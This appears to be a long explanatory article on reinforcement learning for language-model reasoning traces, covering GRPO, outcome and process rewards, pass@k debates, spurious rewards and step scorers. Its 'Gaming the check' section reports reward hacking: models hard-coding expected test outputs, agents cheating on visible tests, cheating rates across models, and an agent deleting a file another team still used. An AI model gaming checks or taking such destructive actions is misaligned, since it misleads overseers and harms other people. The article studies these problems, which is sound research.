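# Reinforcement Learning on Reasoning Traces: Conciseness, Correctness and Self-Correction in Language Models

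## What does it mean to reward a reasoning trace?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Since about 2022 researchers have got better answers to mathematical and logical questions by having the model write out intermediate steps first. That intermediate text is the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Given the sum 27 + 15, a model might write:

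> 27 is 20 and 7, and 15 is 10 and 5. The tens make 30. The units make 12. Together that is 42. Answer: 42.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. At first, users prompted models to write traces with worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", and developers fine-tuned models on traces written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces, and the developer scores the results and adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. How far this makes the reasoning concise, correct, self-correcting and easy to check, as people often claim it does, depends a good deal on what the developer scores.

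### Sampling, scoring, updating

Training repeats a cycle of three steps. First, software draws several complete responses to the same question from the current model. Each response, including the trace and the answer, is called a rollout. Rollouts differ because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Second, a scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, called the reward. Third, an algorithm changes the model's weights slightly, so that tokens from rollouts with rewards above a baseline become more probable and tokens from the others become less probable. This step is called the policy update, because "policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses tokens. The next cycle uses the updated model.

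This cycle never gives the model a correct solution, so it can only amplify what the model already writes occasionally. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a base model never samples a right answer to a question, there is no reward signal to learn from. This is one reason researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct, alongside ordinary accuracy.

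### What the score attaches to, and who gives it

An outcome reward scores only the final answer. For 27 + 15, an answer of 42 earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, regardless of the reasoning before it. A process reward scores the trace, either step by step or as a whole. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the difference in terms of timing. An outcome reward gives zero to every token except the last, while a step-level reward gives a score at the end of each step. Since a trace can run to thousands of tokens, an outcome reward is a very sparse signal.

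The score can come from three sources. A verifier is a program that checks an output by rule, for instance by matching the answer against a key or running code against tests. A human rater reads the output and judges it, often by choosing the better of two responses. An AI judge is a language model that does the rater's job. Training often uses verdicts from people and AI judges indirectly, through a reward model, a network trained on past verdicts to predict the score of a new response. According to Pan and colleagues, human labels are expensive, AI judges have biases such as a preference for their own output, and verifiers work only where there is a right answer to check against.

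The choice of scorer is separate from the choice of what to score. A formal proof checker is a verifier that tests every step, while a human rater may read only the last line. So when a developer says it "trained the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning", readers still don't know whether a person or program examined the reasoning.

### One advantage for every token

The baseline in the update step needs a definition, and the usual one now comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) still calls it the most popular way to train reasoning models. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict the reward to be expected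 from each point in the text. GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts for the same question with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a model samples four rollouts for 27 + 15 and only one ends in 42, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. With three right and one wrong, each correct rollout gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so the rarer result always has the larger advantage in absolute value. When all four score the same, every advantage is zero and, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, the model learns nothing from the question on that pass.

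Comparing within a group also adjusts for difficulty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a reward of 0.6, which may be excellent for a hard theorem but poor for easy arithmetic. The update then scales the change to each token's probability by the advantage, limits how far a single update can move that probability, and, in the original version, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

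Under an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose the one correct rollout reads: "7 and 5 make 13. 20 and 10 make 29. 13 and 29 make 42." The first two sums are wrong, but their errors cancel, so the verifier accepts the answer and both sums get +1.73. An opening remark about thinking carefully would get +1.73 too. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) notes that it makes no difference whether a token belongs to "a pivotal deduction or a stylistic filler". Correct steps in a failed rollout are likewise penalized along with the mistakes. If a trace correctly finds 12 and 30 but then adds them up to 32, the two correct steps get the same −0.58 as the wrong one. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) uses this kind of case to motivate a finer-grained method.

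This is the credit-assignment problem, and it is less serious over many samples than in a single rollout. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) contains a relevant proof. Let p be the chance that the model, continuing from a given point in the trace, reaches a correct solution. A token's true advantage is the change it causes in p, and the changes along a trace add up to the reward minus the starting value of p. Suppose p starts at 0.25, a good first step raises it to 0.5, a filler sentence leaves it there, a slip lowers it to 0.4, and a final step that repairs the slip raises it to 1. The changes are +0.25, 0, −0.1 and +0.6, which sum to 0.75. GRPO credits every token in that rollout with the whole 0.75 (before dividing by the standard deviation). But filler appears in both failed and successful rollouts, so over enough samples its rewards and penalties cancel, while steps that raise p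 receive a net reward.

So outcome reward can favour useful reasoning on average, but it is very noisy when a question gets only a few rollouts. The proof is also limited because p measures only progress towards a right *answer*. A guess that is usually right, or a shortcut that happens to work on the training questions, raises p just as a valid deduction does.

Process reward can give different steps of the same rollout different advantages. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a step scorer (a model trained to predict whether each step of a trace is sound or promising) marks every step of every rollout. The algorithm normalises the marks across the whole group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised marks for its own step and all later ones. For example, if two three-step rollouts have marks 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a mark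 of 1 becomes +1 and a mark of 0 becomes −1. Tokens in the first rollout then get +1, 0 and −1, step by step, and tokens in the second get −1, −2 and −1. The second rollout's opening step gets a negative advantage even though it is sound, because both later steps were marked 0.

### Where the claim came from

The claim in its present form dates to September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited reinforcement learning with teaching the model to "recognize and correct its mistakes", break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition with numerical answers, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt per problem, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI also thought people could monitor the model's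 thinking for safety by reading the trace, assuming it was "faithful and legible". The company argued that developers must not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the trace if they wanted to preserve this use. OpenAI did not explain in the post what the training had rewarded, and it kept the raw traces hidden, so outsiders had little to test.

DeepSeek supplied the missing detail a few months later, in a January 2025 preprint and then in *Nature*. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The team started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. A template told the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to using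 the reasoning tags. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the reference and returned 1 or 0. For competition code, test cases determined whether the answer was correct. According to the longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. It also chose not to use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

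The form the traces took inside their tags was a by-product of training the model to give correct answers, since this reward gave no credit for valid steps, brevity or self-correction.

The run used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per update over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million rollouts. AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the team took a majority vote over several answers. Traces lengthened throughout training. Part of that increase came at update 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and length jumped.

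The wording of the traces also changed. Three people listed ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words grew five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after 8,000. Guo and colleagues printed a trace from an intermediate version of the model in which, partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts the problem over. They took this "aha moment" as a sign of self-evolution and wrote that, instead of teaching the model how to solve a problem, "we simply provide it with the ...".

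The numbers support a narrower reading. A longer trace has room for more of every word, so a rising count of "wait" does not by itself mean that the model reconsiders more often per line. The late spike in "wait" also occurred close to the change in the length limit. The team reports that the base model's training text already contained a substantial amount of material resembling reasoning traces. Liu and colleagues found the same sort of self-reflection in the base model before any reinforcement learning, and they attribute some of the growth in length to a bias in GRPO's formula.

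Guo and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek-R1, they added several other kinds of training. They fine-tuned the base model on thousands of traces rewritten in a conversational style, and they introduced a reward for the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. This language reward is a process reward in the plain sense, because it scores the trace itself. In a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the language stable, left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly.

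For simple sums, the DeepSeek-R1 team gave another model short samples to imitate, including one that works out 5 + 4 in three sentences. The brevity of such traces is therefore partly due to imitation, and readers cannot assume that outcome reward made a DeepSeek-R1 trace concise. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that even the finished model overthought some simple questions.

### Four claims in one

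The general claim combines four statements: that reward makes traces shorter, makes their steps sounder, teaches the model to correct real errors, and produces traces a reader can check. A training run can support one of these and contradict another. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became far more accurate while its traces grew longer and stayed hard to read.

Evidence that a method makes reasoning more concise is a lower token count on the same questions with no loss of accuracy. Average length alone can be misleading because it also falls when a model stops early on hard problems or when the test contains more easy questions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, already uses fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones. A method that halves a model's traces may still leave them longer than the base model's if earlier training had made them several times longer.

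Testing how sound the steps are requires grading them independently of the answer, and the informative cases are rollouts whose answer is right. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports such a test on 239 correct rollouts from AIME problems. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, graded the rollouts separately, without knowing which training method had produced them. They sorted each derivation as rigorous, mostly sound, wrong in a step that the answer depended on, or unclear. The judges agreed on 228 rollouts, and a further pass by Claude together with manual review settled the other 11. This agreement is reassuring but does not rule out that both judges miss the same kinds of error.

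If training improves the reasoning, grades of the reasoning should also rise as training goes on. In *FAPO* (2025), which used a Qwen3-32B model as the grader, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30% while accuracy rose. Accuracy can therefore rise without the reasoning behind correct answers becoming sound more often.

A model corrects its own error when its trace contains a wrong result, it detects the mistake without outside help, and its final answer is right. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, to distinguish it from repairs prompted by a failed unit test or a user's complaint. A convincing study counts changes from wrong to right, rather than occurrences of the word "wait", and subtracts changes from right to wrong, since a model that revises indiscriminately will also change correct answers. Another check is to cut the trace just before the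 reflection, make the model answer immediately, and see whether accuracy drops.

Whether readers can check a trace has to be tested on readers. Researchers can give people, or a weaker model, a set of answers with their traces, some of the answers wrong, and see whether they tell right from wrong more reliably or faster than readers who see only the answers. Performance on the wrong answers matters most, because a fluent trace may simply make readers more trusting. OpenAI's two adjectives, legible and faithful, also need separate tests. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow and check the text; faithfulness is whether the text states the considerations that produced the answer. A model could reach 42 by a route it never writes down and then print a flawless column addition, and a reader could verify every line without learning how the model got the answer.

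## Does rewarding right answers produce sound reasoning?

Outcome reward makes sound reasoning more common, at least in the mathematical settings that researchers have studied most closely, but it also rewards unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from new ability and how much from more reliable use of existing ability.

### What a verifier checks

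Developers train most reasoning models on questions whose answers a program can check, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls this the standard way to obtain long reasoning traces in checkable fields such as mathematics and competitive programming.

The simplest verifier is an answer matcher. It extracts the final answer, usually from a box specified in the prompt, and compares it with a reference answer. A crude matcher wrongly treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers.

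For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests. The verifier runs the model's code on chosen inputs and gives a reward of 1 if every output is as expected. Passing shows that the code works on those inputs, but it is not direct evidence that the code works on others. For example, if a sorting function is tested only on the lists [3, 1, 2] and [9, 4], a function that stores the two sorted lists and returns the right one will pass. The tests also don't check any explanation the model wrote before the code.

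A formal proof checker is much stricter than an answer matcher, which can accept a solution in which two errors cancel out. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every inference must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. Lean checks each inference, so it rejects a proof that contains such errors. The developer gives a reward of 1 only if the whole proof passes with no placeholders for missing parts. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, its 2024 theorem-proving system, with reward from Lean.

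Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof or Bluff?* that this strictness can lead a checker to reject an otherwise valid proof over a minor error, and that formal languages make poor use of a model's skill with ordinary language. The credit-assignment problem also remains, because the reward covers the whole proof.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its writer meant. For example, subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and someone who forgets this can easily write down a different theorem from the intended one. A valid proof of the wrong theorem receives full reward. Lean also doesn't check the ordinary-language trace that a model may write before its formal proof, and this trace can be muddled or irrelevant.

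### Solving more problems, or solving the same ones more often?

When a model gives more right answers after training, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now reliably solve problems that it previously solved only occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%.

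Accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% while lowering the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, mainly Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters but also LLaMA-3.1-8B, with versions trained on outcome reward. The trained models scored higher on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points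 at k = 128. Two trained models known for strong AIME results were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models at k = 1 but still fell behind as k increased. In a training run by the team, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined.

Yue and colleagues found that the AIME 2024 problems a trained model could solve were almost a subset of those its base model could solve. For two AIME problems, they also calculated how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, and found that they resembled responses the base model was already likely to write. They concluded that the training makes existing solutions easier to sample and adds no new ones. In contrast, a model fine-tuned to imitate traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem they tried.

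AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so with hundreds of attempts a model may get some of them right through bad reasoning or luck. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read traces by hand for problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. They also found the same crossover on programming problems, where they consider it nearly impossible to pass every unit test by guessing.

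The AIME check is too small to show how much lucky answers raise the base model's curve on hard mathematics, but it shows that the base model can sometimes reason its way to an answer it rarely gets.

### Counting only sound solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k measures the wrong thing. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a rollout as a success only if the answer is right and the trace is accurate and complete. The two metrics can differ widely. If 50 of 1,024 rollouts have the right answer but only two of those have sound traces, a random draw of 64 rollouts has about a 96% chance of including a right answer but only about a 12% chance of including one with a sound trace.

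One example is an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square, then placed the crossing point away from the origin, contradicting the question. Ordinary pass@k still counts the problem as solved because the model's final answer, 480, is correct.

Reading thousands of such traces by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used an AI judge, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The judge checked each trace three times. The team calculated results under three rules, accepting a trace if the judge approved it at least once, at least twice, or all three times. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with DAPO, an open-source reinforcement-learning recipe.

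Wen and colleagues reproduced the finding of Yue and colleagues with ordinary pass@k. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The lead was clearest on AIME 2025, which was held after the base model's training data ended. The effect was less clear on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model solved most problems within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers, while the DAPO training questions were mathematics with integer answers.

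The judge is the weak point of this evidence. Having it read each trace three times filters out errors well only if its errors are independent. A judge that wrongly approves 10% of flawed traces would then approve only 0.1% of them all three times, but the same model rereading the same trace is likely to repeat its mistake. The judge's instructions also treated missing steps as errors, so some of the trained model's lead could come from writing out its solutions more fully, which improves a trace but is not the same as reasoning correctly. Wen and colleagues did check difficult cases by hand and considered the judge reliable enough.

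#### Why outcome reward should favour sound traces

Wen and colleagues also proved that if sound traces are more likely than unsound ones to end in the right answer, and the groups of rollouts are large, GRPO gives sound traces a positive average advantage and unsound traces a negative one.

For instance, suppose 30% of traces are sound, and that sound traces reach the right answer with probability α = 0.9 and unsound ones with probability β = 0.2. The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, with a standard deviation of √(0.41 × 0.59) ≈ 0.49. The average normalized reward is then (0.9 − 0.41) / 0.49 ≈ +1.0 for sound traces and (0.2 − 0.41) / 0.49 ≈ −0.43 for unsound ones. Training therefore makes sound traces more common, even though the verifier checks only the final answer.

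The condition is plausible, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β, in which case training can reinforce incorrect reasoning. Even when the condition holds, a bad method can spread if it gives the right answer often enough, because the condition concerns unsound traces as a group. Suppose one such method is right 60% of the time. That is above the mean of 0.41, so traces that use it have an average advantage of about +0.39, and training makes the method more common.

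Much of the disagreement comes from the two groups asking different questions. Yue and colleagues asked whether training lets a model reach answers it could not reach before, while Wen and colleagues asked whether it reaches them by better reasoning. A model can reason better without reaching any new answers. The programming results are still hard for Wen and colleagues to explain, since lucky guesses account for little there. But the programming evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a model called AceReason-Nemotron that found gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024 and a lasting lead over the base model on recent programming problems.

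### Longer training and the 2026 evidence

Yue and colleagues left open whether a much longer training run would overtake the base model. Mingjie Liu and colleagues addressed this question in *ProRL* (2025), claiming in the paper's full title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged a loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. The team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only a single field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration could begin. *ProRL* is therefore evidence against the strict view that training can add nothing, but it does not refute the decline that Yue and colleagues measured.

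A model's pass@256 can fall even as it learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training rather than only the average. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but could no longer solve others that the base model could. As training continued, the losses increasingly offset the gains.

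The same study grouped training problems by how many of eight rollouts were correct, then trained a separate model on each group. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, whereas training on problems the model already solved more often could lower it. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail all eight rollouts in about 66% of cases, so the group with no successes probably mixes problems the model could rarely solve with problems it could not solve at all.

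*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) arrives at a similar explanation. Training improves easy problems far more than hard ones, and learning the hard ones makes the model forget some easy ones. On unfamiliar kinds of task there is little to forget, so gains on previously unsolved problems can show up as higher pass@k. In subjects where the model has trained heavily, forgetting hides these gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are among problems the base model solves only occasionally, and tests a training method that protects them. Most of the method's advantage came from keeping those problems solvable. The experiments covered one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

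For short training runs, several studies support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved after reinforcement learning but not before, when it always chose its most probable next token. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. Much of the improvement from short training came from better formatting, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. Because GSM8K is easy by current standards, the 29 problems provide little evidence about the limits of training on hard mathematics.

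Studies of models' internals have similar findings. *On the Primacy Bias* found that a model's learned representations hardly change during this training, and *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that outcome reward improves results by changing the output distribution, without changing how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. Small internal changes can still matter for reasoning, because a model that goes from occasionally choosing a valid method to nearly always choosing it produces sounder traces, even if it has learned nothing new.

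An experiment with artificial problems shows how such selection works. *Select and Improve* (2026) first fine-tuned models on worked solutions that used forward reasoning, backward reasoning, or a random mixture of the two, then trained them all with reinforcement learning. Each direction suited one of two types of problem. Reinforcement learning extended the one-direction models' skill from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine, but it did not teach them the other direction, and their overall accuracy levelled off at about 60% (forward) and 50% (backward). The model that had seen both directions learned which to use for each type of problem and reached higher accuracy.

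### Right answers from wrong steps

Even if training raises the share of sound traces, many right answers can still rest on bad reasoning. One sign of this is that flawed solutions stayed roughly constant at 30% in *FAPO*. Wen and colleagues saw more progress when they repeated the DAPO training on Qwen2.5-32B. According to their judge, the share of right answers with sound traces rose from the first updates, for both easy and hard training questions.

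That share rose slowly. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. On hard questions, answer accuracy rose faster than the share of sound traces, as expected when the reward depends only on the final answer. Once every rollout for a question has the right answer, the model learns nothing more from that question, even if the reasoning is poor. Grading the reasoning steps themselves is one possible remedy.

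In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs rather than just right answers. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two expert judges marked each solution out of 7. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the 11 averaged 2 points or fewer, and only one of their 168 attempts earned full marks. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

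Some of the mistakes looked like habits that answer matching would encourage. Models noticed a pattern in a few small cases and asserted without proof that it always held. This often works on a question that needs only a number. Many models also put a final answer in a box even when the problem did not require one. In one problem, the task was to find all positive integers k with a certain property. A model called QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualified, but then boxed only the number 2.

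Petrov and colleagues suggested that methods such as GRPO may not be enough for work that demands logical precision. Their scores cannot establish the cause, because Olympiad problems both require proofs and are harder than AIME problems. The judges also saw only the finished solutions, not the reasoning traces, so a model's reasoning might have been better or worse than its written solution.

Those scores no longer reflect what AI can do. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that an advanced version of its Gemini model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for years. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can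 approximate solutions to hard optimization tasks, along with a version for Lean, as Scott Aaronson describes in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). These results show that models can learn to write rigorous proofs, but not that they learned to by being rewarded for matching final answers, since developers can also use Lean or an AI judge to reward proofs.

### Random rewards and the Qwen problem

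Many of these experiments used Alibaba's Qwen models, which is a reason to interpret their results carefully. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math models became substantially more accurate even when the reward was random or favoured wrong answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits them with first demonstrating the effect.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three such rewards. A random reward gives each rollout a 1 with probability 0.5, whatever its answer. An inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. The third rewards rollouts that match a wrong answer the model often gives. None of these can teach a model which solutions are correct, so any improvement must come from something else.

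One possible explanation is memorization. If benchmark questions were in Qwen's original training data, almost any further training might make the model more likely to recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results to this kind of contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* identifies particular layers of the network that it says switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, the second study treated questions that changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, so it would have counted a question the model had actually learned to solve as memorized.

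*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points instead to clipping, the limit GRPO places on each update. The limit is proportional to a token's current probability. At a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Even a random reward can therefore change how spread out the model's choices are, and a model that samples its most likely methods more consistently may score higher if those methods are good. The study used training questions from datasets not listed as sources for Qwen2.5-Math, which makes memorization of those questions less likely, although memorization and clipping could both operate at once.

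So when a Qwen model improves after training on correct answers, the improvement alone does not prove that the correctness of the reward mattered. Researchers need a comparison run with random rewards, and preferably a second model family and problems written after the model's training data ended. Wen and colleagues' AIME 2025 result is their most persuasive because it meets the last condition, but they compared only one pair of Qwen models. Yue and colleagues included a LLaMA model, although most of their evidence also comes from Qwen. If anything, *Spurious Rewards* supports their argument, because a reward that contains no information can only bring out abilities the model already has.

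### Gaming the check

Training can reward an unsound trace that reaches the right answer by luck. A model can also learn to satisfy the verifier without attempting the task, for example by writing a function that stores the expected outputs of its tests. This is called reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Better reasoning does not protect against reward hacking, because a more capable model may be better at finding ways to pass the test without doing the task.

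Cheating is also hard to count. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, either of which can be unreliable. The benchmark instead plants known loopholes in coding and command-line tasks so a program can detect when a model uses one.

The wording of a task can be enough to prompt cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents built on frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any teammate's submission, 33% of the agents cheated.

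How often agents cheat varies enormously between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

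These rates include behavior other than fooling a verifier. For example, Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. We also can't tell from the rates how much of the cheating comes from outcome reward, because they don't show how each developer trained its models. They do show that a capable model need not have a high rate.

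## What does grading each step add to grading the answer?

In several experiments, models trained with step grades learned faster than models trained with answer grades alone, and sometimes ended up more accurate. Far fewer researchers have tested whether step grades make the steps themselves sounder. Unlike an answer key, a learned step scorer can also overrate some kinds of writing, and training can then lead the model to produce more of it.

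### Human labels on school arithmetic

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems, and reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of *right* answers whose trace contains at least one wrong step, according to human annotators.

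In the purest outcome method, the model saw five worked examples and then wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. Software kept the solutions with correct answers, and the team fine-tuned the model on them, repeating the cycle up to five times. The purest process method used no reward. The team fine-tuned the model on solutions written by people.

Other runs used learned scorers. An outcome scorer is trained to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer. For the step scorer, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. At test time the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a scorer picked one.

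| Training | How the final solution was picked | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then right answers only | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Right answers only | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
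| Imitation, then reward from outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

People cite this study in favour of process feedback because of the top two rows. The two models gave about as many right answers, but the one trained only on right answers reached them through faulty steps much more often. The trace figures are rough, since annotators graded only 200 right answers per model and often disagreed. The figures for those two rows are 7.9% and 4.8% if an error counts only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if it counts when either did.

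The process method in that comparison was imitation, so it doesn't show what step *rewards* do. The last two rows are a closer test. Both models started from the same imitation-trained model, and the human step labels produced no measurable gain over a scorer trained only on final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason in their outcome scorer, which agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

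Some errors in the traces were in the wording more than the logic. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to find how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly multiplied 3 by 2, then wrote "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the right answer, 12.

### A better scorer, but no trained solver

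For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected step labels on a much larger scale. Labelers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. They knew the final answer but had no reference solution. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. To make the labels more informative, the team mostly showed labelers solutions with wrong answers that the current scorer rated highly, and retrained the scorer between rounds.

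The finished scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to about 0.25, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower the score of a long solution.

A model built on GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Lightman and colleagues report that the solution ranked highest by the step scorer had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome scorer and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of label differed. Step labels again gave better results, at every dataset size.

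Lightman and colleagues got the 78.2% by using the scorer only to choose among finished solutions, and they state that they did not try to improve the solver with reinforcement learning. They also judged each choice by its final answer, so there is no trace error to compare with the figures of Uesato and colleagues.

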